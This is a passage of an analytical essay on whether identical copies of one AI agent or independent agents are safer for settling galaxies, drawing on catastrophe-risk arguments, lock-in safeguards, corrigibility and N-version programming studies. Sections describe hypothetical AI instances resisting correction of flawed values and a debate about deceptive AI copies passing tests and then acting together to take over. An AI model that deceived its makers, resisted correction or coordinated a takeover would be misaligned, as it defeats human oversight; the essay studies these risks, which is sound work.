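Independence is worth more if doubling the share of galaxies secured less than doubles the value. Suppose value rises with the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the galaxies gives half the value. The three copies would then have an expected value of 89.6% of the maximum, and the three independent agents 91.6%. On a more extreme view, one flourishing galaxy is as good as three, and all that matters is avoiding total loss. The expected values are then 94.9% for the copies and 99.7% for the independent agents.

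People often hold a view like this because they think value might have an upper limit, so each further galaxy adds less as the total approaches it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this works only if the limit applies to the difference our civilization makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, our contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the limit, and value is again linear in practice. But a view that limits the value of the difference we make can reject an option even when it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of total value. So the case for independence is weak if it rests only on diminishing value.

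Having at least one sound survivor also matters for a more practical reason, which applies on linear views too. A sound instance might resettle an empty galaxy or correct a neighbour's faulty design. If one sound survivor could eventually restore all three, the expected share would be 94.9% for the copies and 99.7% for the independent agents. The averages are no longer equal because a failed instance can now recover if another is sound, and identical copies with a ruinous shared flaw have no sound instance to restore them.

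How much of this gain is available depends on the failure. Accidents leave empty places to resettle. An instance would welcome having a design flaw repaired but might resist having a flaw in its values corrected. Help also has to arrive before the expansion of space puts the galaxy out of reach.

### When one bad instance can ruin everything

The analysis so far assumes that a flawed instance wastes only its own galaxy. If it can ruin the others too, independent agents are riskier than copies. Ten agents with independent 5% flaw risks have a 40% chance of including at least one flawed agent, compared with 5% for ten copies. With a hundred, the chance rises to 99.4% for independent agents and stays at 5% for copies. To bring the risk for ten independent agents down to 5%, their makers would have to cut each agent's risk to about 0.5%, a tenth of the risk of the agent they could have copied.

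On some views of value, a single instance can destroy much of a civilization's value without leaving its own galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a view that counts good and bad things separately and caps each. Suppose a paradise around one star gets more than halfway to the cap on good, and a correspondingly terrible society around one star gets more than halfway to the cap on bad. Then a civilization of 10²² stars that is wonderful except for one star's worth of misery still loses over half of the achievable value.

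On this view, copies have a higher expected score than independent agents. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of a value flaw that makes it create misery, and the limits on good and bad are scored as +1 and −1. With billions of independent agents, about one in twenty creates misery, so both limits are nearly reached and the total is close to 0. Copies either all have the flaw or all lack it, so they have a 95% chance of scoring close to +1 and a 5% chance of scoring close to −1, which averages about 0.9.

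That result depends on there being a limit to how bad misery can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful limit implausible, because it seems possible to make any dystopia twice as bad by making it much larger. If every miserable galaxy counts equally, copies and independent agents produce the same expected amount of misery, and this argument for copies fails. The case for copies is stronger when the ruin is physical.

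### Dangers that could destroy a galactic civilization

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argued that spreading out could make humanity less safe, because some dangers might destroy a civilization of any size and only one settlement would have to release one. Stone's examples include self-replicating machines that hunt down other civilizations, vacuum decay (which Ord called vacuum collapse), and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. If 100 billion star systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of releasing such a danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10% per century and over 99% within fifty centuries.

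Stone concluded that people should not travel to other stars until they have a way to govern the settlers. The government would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them, be impossible to overthrow or evade, know and watch every route to catastrophe, and have the power to prevent it. Stone noted that some of these requirements basically describe God. They also come close to describing a coordinating agent. If Stone is right, sending out instances of one agent is safer than sending out billions of independent powers, provided the agent is sound.

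How much this matters depends on whether the dangers are real. Vacuum decay, if it is possible, would be the hardest to defend against. According to quantum field theory, empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. It would then be metastable, meaning that it withstands small disturbances but could drop to a lower state after a large enough one. The change would spread as a bubble at nearly the speed of light, with different physics inside, and would destroy everything it reached.

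Physicists disagree about whether anyone could cause this. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 researchers and received 20 answers. The average probability that our vacuum is metastable was 45.6%. When asked how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum, eleven respondents said 0% and five gave answers from 90% to 100%. The paper reports an average of 18.8%, which is inconsistent with those counts, since five answers of at least 90% would alone bring the average to at least 22.5%. The counts are more informative than the average because hardly anyone gave an answer near the middle.

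Four of the sceptics reasoned that if anything could trigger the decay, something in the hot early universe or in the 13.7 billion years since would already have done it. Respondents with estimates near 100% reasoned that a sufficiently advanced and motivated civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. Both arguments have gaps. The laws of physics might allow a lower state without providing any means of reaching it. And the essay *Destroying the universe* points out that nature has not produced every possible kind of event. High-energy cosmic rays show that collisions between two particles are safe up to very high energies, but they reveal little about carefully arranged collisions of many particles.

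*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25%. The most closely studied route, which uses the Higgs field that gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule of energy. But many Higgs particles would have to converge on a tiny region in an extremely precise arrangement. No known method comes close to producing that arrangement, and cruder collisions would create debris that spoiled it.

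If triggering the decay takes engineering that precise, nobody is likely to do it by accident, so the risk depends on whether anybody wants to. Stone thinks the most likely motive for causing a catastrophe on this scale would be a wish to end immense suffering. Copies that share the agent's goals would mostly share its answer to whether that could ever be justified, so copying replaces billions of separate decisions with something close to a single one.

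Even vacuum decay might not destroy every instance. An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread at the speed of light, with a bubble of vacuum decay starting in some galaxies as soon as settlers arrive. The bubbles also travel at the speed of light, and because space is expanding, each can reach only a limited distance. In this model, ten expected triggers leave about 64% of the settled galaxies intact, a hundred leave about 11% and a thousand leave about 1%. The surviving galaxies are mostly at the frontier, where bubbles that start behind them never catch up.

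Those figures are close to a best case. If the settlers are slow enough for the bubbles to catch the frontier, the surviving share falls exponentially as triggers become more common. If billions of independent agents each had a 5% chance of triggering the decay, they would lose practically everything whether or not the bubbles could catch the frontier.

### Objections to Stone's argument

A commenter on Stone's post pointed out that repeated chances do not always add up to near certainty, because no number of settlements can cause a danger that the laws of physics rule out. Given the 25% estimate that vacuum decay is possible, the total risk from it cannot exceed 25%, however many agents there are. Suppose each of ten independent agents has a 5% chance of triggering the decay if physics allows it. The overall risk is 25% of 40%, or about 10%, while for ten copies that share one 5% flaw it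 is 1.25%. Copies keep the same relative advantage, but adding independent agents no longer makes a catastrophe inevitable. Stone replied that even if each danger on the list is doubtful, one or two are probably real, and that the list probably includes fewer than half of those that exist.

Other commenters doubted that attackers would win. Destroying something from far away takes a lot of energy concentrated on a small target, and the target can keep moving unpredictably. According to one estimate cited in the comments on Rendall's post, a laser is effective against anything that can react only within about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon. Stone answered this sort of objection by arguing that a self-replicating probe could study the defences and redesign itself to beat them. Nobody has shown which side would win. If the defenders would, hostile machines are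 much less of a threat to the whole civilization, and a few flawed agents among many sound ones would do limited harm.

Some commenters accepted the dangers and expected people to deal with them, for example by sending AI monitors with every group of settlers to enforce the law. That would address much of Stone's concern, but the monitors would also be copies of one design, and a flaw in it would leave every settlement unguarded against the same danger.

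Ord, who also commented, pointed out that shared goals do not remove the risk of accidents, which grows with the number of settlements. Ord had long thought that all settlements should be bound by a common constitution, but had not noticed that this risk would remain. In Ord's example, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle lost planets unless all are lost in the same century. Two planets are much safer than one, and the risk is lowest at about six. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the chance of total destruction is about 63% per century.

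Shared goals would not protect copies of a coordinating agent from accidents caused by bad luck rather than by a shared decision. A million instances that each ran the same dangerous experiment, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, would face the same odds as a million agents with different goals. Ord suggested limiting what most settlements can do, for instance by using some star systems only to gather energy, or by letting people live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. A coordinating agent could build such limits into every instance, but it would have to know about the danger before the instances left, or warn each one before it ran the experiment.

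## Would any copy notice a flaw they all share?

An instance would probably notice a design flaw eventually, because the flaw would make it fail at something it was trying to do. It might also discover a value flaw by learning from old records that its makers had wanted something else, but no instance would have a reason to treat that discovery as a problem.

### What agreement is worth

Redundant systems find errors by comparing answers. Suppose two instances each work out whether a habitat will hold, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting the yes-or-no answer wrong. They disagree about 2% of the time, which shows that one of them is wrong, though not which one. When they agree, there is about a one in 10,000 chance that both are wrong.

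Now suppose the instances never slip but share a formula that has a 1% chance of being wrong. They always agree, so comparing their answers doesn't make an error less likely, and adding a thousand more instances with the same formula wouldn't help. If both kinds of error are possible, comparing two instances removes nearly all the risk from slips but leaves the 1% risk from the formula.

Instances in different galaxies will often make different decisions because they face different problems, so those differences do not reveal errors. One instance might build thicker habitats than another because its star is more violent, and both could be right. To check the first instance's decision, the second would need the first's measurements, and would then run the same program on the same data and get the same result.

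Checking identical instances against the outside world can still reveal a flaw they all share. Comparing the two guidance units of Ariane 5 would not have exposed their shared software error, but a simulated flight could have.

### Which instances hear of a design flaw in time

A design flaw eventually produces evidence, such as a collapsed habitat or a dead reactor. *AGI and Lock-in* argues similarly that large faults in stored information tend to be noticeable, either because they come with a visible accident or because the system malfunctions at once. A fault that matters only in rare situations is easier to miss.

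The first instance to run into a design flaw can warn the others, but whether the warning helps depends on what triggers the failure. Suppose a reactor design fails a thousand years after startup, and home starts one on the day the ships leave with the same design on board. When home's reactor fails in year 1,000, home sends a warning that reaches Andromeda in year 2,501,000. A ship travelling there at 80% of the speed of light will not arrive until about year 3,125,000. Even at 99% of the speed of light, a ship would arrive about 24,000 years after the warning.

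Warnings between settlements are less reliable. Suppose two ships leave home in opposite directions at 80% of the speed of light, and the one with the shorter journey discovers the flaw on arrival. Its warning must travel back past home and catch up with the other ship. It does so before the other ship arrives only if the second destination is more than nine times as far from home as the first. The expansion of space lengthens the delays, and some instances will be too far apart for any warning to arrive.

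If a date triggers the shared flaw, as when a counter in every copy's clock runs out of digits, all the copies fail together and no warning arrives in time. If the trigger is a rare local event, a warning reaches nearly all nearby copies in time. For example, if a copy meets the trigger once in a billion years on average, a copy 2.5 million light-years away has only about a 0.25% chance of meeting it while the warning is on its way.

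The instance that meets the flaw also has to work out what went wrong and survive long enough to send a message. Its neighbours might notice its silence, but they couldn't tell from that alone whether the cause was a design flaw or an asteroid. Even an instance that survives could misdiagnose the failure. If the instances share a mistaken theory of materials, each might blame its collapsed habitats on local radiation.

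### Why a value flaw looks like success

The agent in the earlier example counts only bacteria as flourishing life. An instance that has filled its galaxy with bacteria reports complete success, and every instance that reads the report agrees. If one galaxy ended up with forests and cities instead, the other instances would consider it the failure and offer to help correct it.

None of this requires the instances to be stupid or badly informed. An instance could have all of its makers' letters on file and understand that they did not have bacteria in mind, but treat this as a fact about the makers rather than a reason to change its own goal. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection favoured ancestors with many descendants do not usually respond by having as many children as they can. The uncorrected instance would also have a reason to resist correction, according to Omohundro's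 argument for goal preservation, because a corrected instance would produce fewer bacteria.

Contact with outsiders has sometimes shown supporters of a bad system that it was bad. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously richer and happier. But this comparison could persuade only party members who already cared whether people were rich and happy, so the flaw it revealed was closer to a flaw in the system's design than in their goals. An agent that cares only about bacteria could study a happy alien society and notice only that it had too few bacteria.

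### Checks that use the original goal as the standard

Identical copies with identical inputs never disagree, so *AGI and Lock-in* proposes safeguards that vary what the copies know and the order in which they learn it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three grounds for suspecting that a copy has drifted. The simplest is that its wishes plainly contradict the original values. The second is that a less-informed version, after hearing a short but faithful summary of those wishes, is confident that the copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken. An institution could assign limited AI systems to search for summaries that provoke this reaction. The third is that the copy's verdict depends on something the copy itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

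In the first two tests, the standard is the original goal. A fresh copy of the bacteria-loving agent also counts only bacteria, so it would approve a plan to replace a forest with bacteria. It would flag only a copy that had come to prefer the forest.

The test for irrelevant influences can catch one kind of original error, a vague or contradictory goal. Copies with such a goal might reach different verdicts if they heard the case in different orders, even though none of them had drifted. De Blanc's agent in the corridor had a vague goal, since "third from the left" turned out to have two readings. The test would miss a goal that was clear but wrong, because the copies would not disagree in this way.

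An institution might also look inside its systems for thoughts that show doubt about its original principles. *AGI and Lock-in* lists such doubts among the discrepancies that testing could reveal, and predicts that the institution could usually find the cause and modify the design until the system behaved as desired. But if the original goal were wrong, a copy's doubt would be valuable because it could expose the mistake. The test cannot distinguish a copy that has found such a mistake from one that has gone astray.

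Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether an institution could keep its goal, not whether the goal is good. They count locking in bad values as a possible existential catastrophe. They also warn that their measures could suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, which they hope many people would want.

### Several interpreters with one origin

The institution also has to decide who interprets the goal. Each supervisor could form its own understanding, or a central source could interpret the goal while supervisors check only that other systems intend to do what the source wants. For a complex goal, *AGI and Lock-in* leans towards a central source, as far as the speed of light allows. The institution can then devote substantial resources to getting each interpretation right. Systems ask the source for a ruling on unfamiliar cases, and because they all follow the same ruling,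 different parts of the institution are less likely to develop slightly different values and fight over them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that centralization has downsides, "such as having a single point of failure". To address this, they propose having several sources of interpretation, which settle their disagreements before anyone else uses the result.

Having several interpreters confer helps if one of them drifts or reasons badly. But if they all began as copies of one mind, they bring the same original mistake to the discussion, and the rest of the institution receives a unanimous ruling. The interpreters also have to be close enough to confer, so instances in different galaxies would each need their own panel, and every panel would start with the same mistake.

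The tools in *AGI and Lock-in* would be more useful against a value flaw if the makers used them before the first copy left. If the candidate were an emulated human, for example, testers could hold thousands of separate conversations with copies of that person, immerse some copies in simulated environments for years, and monitor their neural activity for signs of dishonesty. The makers would use the results to compare the candidate with what they themselves wanted, so they would have a chance of noticing the flaw. An institution without rivals could take its time over the testing.

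The makers might still knowingly accept an agent whose values didn't fully match their own. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a group could prefer one handover to an AI system that mostly shared its values over an imperfect handover to each new generation. A coordinating agent would carry whatever difference the makers accepted to every galaxy.

### Systems that are sound or flawed together

How much the makers could learn before launch depends partly on whether earlier systems fail visibly and separately. In 2020, AI safety researchers debated an argument that the first advanced AI systems would be very similar, so either all of them would be aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their makers intended, or none would.

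The argument rests largely on cost. Training an advanced system would take far more computing power than running it, so its owner would run many copies instead of training a new system for each job. Most other organizations would buy or license a copy. Those that built their own would imitate the method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. The first systems would then help build their successors and pass on their soundness or flaws. Smaller and more reckless developers might eventually try something different, but by then their systems would be too far behind to matter much.

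If this is right, sound systems will probably never have a chance to expose flawed ones. The risk is greatest with a system that deceives its makers. Once it had passed its tests, its owners would deploy many copies. The copies could wait until they were strong enough and then all act at once, so people would have no small failure to learn from.

One critic replied that the argument's proponent had to specify what is homogeneous. Systems may share a learning algorithm but differ in fine-tuning, additional training that adapts a system to a particular task, and their alignment may depend on that training. The critic still expected systems to be aligned to a similar degree, because people would work to align them all. The proponent answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only shows it which task to do, and does not change whether it is really trying to do what people want. Another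 participant thought fine-tuning might produce more or less a different model.

The critic also doubted that warnings would disappear. A flawed system might be too incompetent to hide its flaw, or it might try to deceive people and get caught. If its owners were about to replace it, it might gamble on a plan that was unlikely to work. A researcher might demonstrate the flaw. According to the critic, homogeneity prevents only one kind of warning, in which a different AI system exposes the flaw. The proponent thought homogeneity also made two other kinds less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle, and because a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement will have similar goals.

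Another participant compared deceptive systems to a crew planning a mutiny. The crew's strength and discontent can grow gradually, but the captain gets no warning because they keep quiet until they expect to win. The critic accepted that a failed attempt to take over the world might never happen, but still expected smaller incidents. Assuming gradual progress and a still unsolved problem, the critic gave a 95% chance of an incident with minor damage, 60% for one with major damage, and 20% for a failed takeover.

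AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah* includes a similar exchange. Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected gradual development to let people correct AI systems already in use. People had kept using systems with known fairness problems while fixing them, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The interviewer, Asya Bergal, raised the worry that people might miss some of a system's flaws and then deploy a more powerful system that deceived them.

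The people affected by unfairness can see it and complain, so it is a favourable example for Shah. Bergal's worry better fits a coordinating agent whose makers have missed a flaw in its values. Gradual development could help the makers if they first built a series of weaker agents and learned from the ones that went wrong. It would do little once the copies had left, because the only observers in most galaxies would then be copies that saw nothing wrong.

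### A goal that leaves room for mistakes

An agent would have a motive to look for flaws in its values if its goal allowed for them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, the agent's makers could tell it to bring about whatever they would consider flourishing after long and careful thought, instead of giving it a fixed definition.

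Counting only bacteria would then be a design flaw rather than a value flaw, because it would be a mistaken belief about what the goal required. The agent would want to correct it for the same reason it would want to correct a wrong formula for the strength of its habitats, and the first instance to discover the mistake would warn the others.

This works only if the makers describe the process of reflection correctly. They must specify whose reflection counts, what those people may learn, and when they have thought long enough. An error in any of these is also a flaw in the agent's values, so the agent will protect it. If the founders share a prejudice that no argument acceptable to them can shift, every instance will keep that prejudice even after careful reflection.

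Safeguards against drift can also block changes that come from reflection. Suppose the founders' stored minds regard slavery as natural, and later copies conclude that it is wrong. A fresh copy that heard a summary of this view might be quite sure that something had corrupted the later copies. Relaxing the safeguards would let the new view through, but also bad arguments. Instances that reflected separately might also hear the arguments in different orders and reach different conclusions, so they could end up with different goals even if they all used the same process.

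The agent could avoid some of these difficulties by reflecting before it sent out any copies. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a group that first makes society stable in other ways, then thinks about its values for hundreds of years and commits to them gradually as it becomes more confident. That delay is short compared with journeys of millions of years. The group would still have to decide when to stop reflecting, and the copies would carry any mistake that remained.

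### Accepting correction from someone else

The agent could instead accept corrections from outside even when it saw nothing wrong with its goal, a willingness that AI safety researchers call corrigibility. Formation Research, an organization that studies how undesirable values or regimes could become permanent, proposes corrigibility as one remedy for the rigidity that error correction gives to digital minds. A corrigible system might be able to keep its goal perfectly stable but could still let others change it.

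Some of Formation Research's other proposals would do less about a shared value flaw. One is to add random noise to a running neural network's weights. This would make instances disagree, but nothing would steer the changes towards what the makers wanted, and the organization expects that it would usually make the system less capable. Restarting an instance would help only if it relearned its goals from better material. Limiting an instance's working life would stop the harm, but a better replacement would have to be available. Formation Research had roughly human-level systems in mind, and concedes that a built-in restart would fail if the system could modify its own architecture.

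Corrigibility assumes a corrector who does not share the flaw. A coordinating agent that governed everything within reach would therefore have to leave some people or minds free to form their own views and act on them. It would also have to want to hear their corrections. An agent that cared only about bacteria might ignore the corrections or manipulate whoever sent them. The makers would have to build acceptance of correction into the goal itself, so that the agent preserved it along with the rest of the goal.

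An instance that accepts corrections can also accept bad ones. An impostor, or a corrector with flawed values, could change every instance that accepted their corrections. Requiring several correctors to agree would reduce this danger, but only if they were unlikely to make the same mistake.

People on Earth could not supervise an instance in Andromeda, but they could discover a flaw in its values by studying the instance at home, which would have the same flaw. If the ship travelled at 80% of the speed of light, a correction sent at light speed within about 600,000 years of the ship's departure would reach Andromeda first. A later correction would arrive after the bacteria had begun to spread.

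The makers could remove the delay by sending correctors with the ships, perhaps as emulations of the founders' minds. Those correctors would be copies too, so they would carry any blind spots they had to every galaxy. They could still catch the agent's mistakes if their own mistakes were different. But the founders also chose the agent's goal, and their emulations could easily repeat any mistake the founders made in choosing it.

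## How independently do separately built versions fail?

Copying an agent also copies its mistakes, so an obvious alternative is to build each instance separately. In the earlier model of shared flaws, separately built agents rarely all failed together, but only because the model assumed their flaws were independent. Software engineers have tested that assumption in N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s in which separate people or teams write several versions of a program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority output. Experiments have found that such versions fail together much more often than independence predicts, though less often than identical copies would.

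### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The program bases its decision on fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points from a simulated radar fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any books.

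Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

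Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected count (*z* = 100.51), while a *z* of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

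Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, or mistakes in the program text, and about half of them involved more than one program. One shared fault was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can treat one point as the corner of an angle and check whether the angle is 180 degrees. But the points are also in line if the angle is zero, and more than one programmer forgot this case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on each of those 37 occasions.

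Working at different universities or having more experience did little to prevent shared faults. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other people's. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem they had found most difficult.

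Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures, because some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. So two agents could fail in the same situations even if their makers had compared the designs and found no mistake in common.

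### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing and that the 200 tests were only an entry check. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson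 conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been chosen to be difficult.

The critics also cited their own UCLA experiment with six versions of a flight-control program, in which only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But that experiment counted identical faults and did not test whether the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson added that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that the programs had little room to differ. A group led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

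Neither side had much evidence about the effect of using students and small programs. The UCLA programmers were students too, and all the programs were small by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson guessed that professionals' errors might even be more alike than those of students, whose mistakes could be more random.

Another objection, from one critic, was that only matching errors should count as failures. If two of three versions fail in different ways, the voter gets three different answers and can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. Which view is right depends on what the system is for. A railway in Gothenburg ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed, which is safe for trains, but an aircraft in flight can't stop.

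Bishop later gave a better reason to doubt that the effect would be as large on other tasks, in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995). Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of several conditions holds. A mistake about one condition has no effect when another condition holds, because the answer is "yes" anyway. Even unrelated mistakes in two versions can therefore cause failures only on inputs where all the other conditions are false, so the failures tend to coincide. If one input in 100 is like this, the versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. The launch program contains many such combinations of conditions, and Bishop suggested that it might be something of a worst case.

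Later experiments support both sides to some extent. The NASA programs left little room for this masking effect, but they still shared many faults because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. According to Bishop, voting among three of them cut the average failure rate by only a factor of four. A later flight-control experiment used a stricter development process and much more testing, and eleven of its twelve versions ended up with no known faults. The critics were right that careful work reduces shared faults, but they had not shown that the remaining failures would be independent.

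Voting still reduced failures in the original experiment. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

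### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Imagine that a very large number of programmers each write a version. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of these versions that fail on input *x*, which is a measure of how difficult that input is. The chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen input is the average difficulty:

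*p* = E[θ].

Now choose two versions at random. Their authors worked separately, so for any particular input *x*, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of this square. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ).

If two separately written versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability *p*². Variance in difficulty across inputs adds to this probability, and that variance is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Some inputs are nearly always harder than others, so we should expect the versions to fail together with probability greater than *p*².

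Suppose that 1% of inputs cause half of all versions to fail and the other 99% cause no failures. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, and two separately built versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%. That is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent, which would be 0.005² = 0.0025%. Two identical copies would fail together on 0.5% of inputs, so building the second version separately halves the risk of a joint failure. If failures were independent, it would cut the risk by a factor of 200.

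If the first version fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%.

Adding more versions still helps, but slowly. In the example, each extra version halves the chance that all of them fail. With ten versions, that chance is about one in 100,000. If they failed independently, it would be about one in 10²³.

Very reliable versions can still be far from independent, because dependence comes from the variance in difficulty, which can be large relative to *p*² even when the average failure rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a population of programs that fail on only about two inputs in 10,000, where no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. A majority vote among five of these programs fails about a hundredth as often as a single program, whereas under independence the improvement would be more than 100,000-fold.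 Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, when five would be enough if they failed independently.

Majority voting also makes failure more likely on inputs that defeat more than half of the versions. If an input defeats 60% of versions, a vote among three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as more versions are added. In the example where difficult inputs defeat half of the versions, a vote among three fails on 0.5% of inputs, the same as a single version. A system that needs only one working version would still benefit from having three.

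Instances in different galaxies are more like a system that needs only one working version, because they are too far apart to vote and one survivor might resettle the other galaxies. The formula fits them best if an "input" is a challenge that all of them eventually face, such as building a reactor that runs safely for a million years. Some of these challenges will be harder than others, and separate teams are likely to fail at the hard ones.

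### Methods that fail on different inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all draw their versions from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions developed by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for programmers who use method A may be easy for those who use method B. If θ_A and θ_B are the two functions, with averages *p*_A and *p*_B, then

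P(both fail) = *p*_A*p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Since a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions built by different methods could fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose versions A and B each have trouble with 1% of inputs and fail half the time on those. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. If their difficult inputs don't overlap, they never fail together. If half of A's difficult inputs are also difficult for B, they fail together on 0.125% of inputs, 50 times the independent rate. To match the independent rate, they could share only 1% of their difficult inputs, the overlap expected by chance. Any tendency for the same inputs to be difficult for both would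 make joint failures more common than that.

Bishop describes real faults from an experiment on software for shutting down nuclear reactors. A fault in one program sometimes produced a 1 instead of a 0, while a fault in a similar function of another program sometimes produced a 0 instead of a 1, so the two functions were never wrong at the same time. Nobody had planned this, and the researchers discovered it by examining the finished programs.

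Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. Engineers would need many versions built by each method to estimate how difficult an input is for that method, and a real project might have two or three versions in total. They were more confident of the weaker claim that, if two methods are equally reliable, a system that needs only one working version can be expected to do better with one version from each method than with two from the same method.

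If one method is less reliable than the other, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two versions built with the better method. Suppose B's versions fail mostly on inputs that are easy for A, but also fail 60% of the time on the inputs that are difficult for A. An A version and a B version would then fail together on at least 0.3% of inputs, compared with 0.25% for two A versions. For systems that decide by majority vote, Littlewood and Miller found that, without assuming conditions that nobody can check in practice, there is no simple rule for when to mix methods.

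### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile-launch experiment with AI systems in place of students. They asked each of 23 language models, run in five coding tools, to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

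On average these versions were more reliable than the students' programs, and 27 of them never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently (*z* = 29.2). Using a different programming language made little difference. Each of the three languages had 419 inputs on which several of its versions failed, and the total across all three was only 429, so these must have been almost entirely the same inputs. Using a different coding tool didn't help much either. Among pairs in which both versions had failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool and 55% of those from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

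The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the AI systems instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form an obtuse triangle. Some rarer failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote in all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. They concluded that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

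The average makes voting look more effective against shared errors than it was. One very bad version failed 10,469 times, more than half of all single-version failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting handles such an outlier well because the other two versions usually outvote it.

The worst group of three still failed 419 times. Voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share, and if the third version is right, the other two outvote it. Nearly every group that failed at all must have failed close to 419 times, since the published totals imply an average of about 416 failures for those groups. The totals are about what one would expect if 18 of the 48 versions shared the same mistake, so that any group with at least two of those 18 failed.

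The experiment covers a single task, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program, so another run would give somewhat different numbers. Ron and colleagues list overlap in the models' training material as a possible reason for the correlation. Such overlap is also a problem for anyone trying to build independent agents, because systems trained separately on the same human writing may learn the same misconceptions.

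### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

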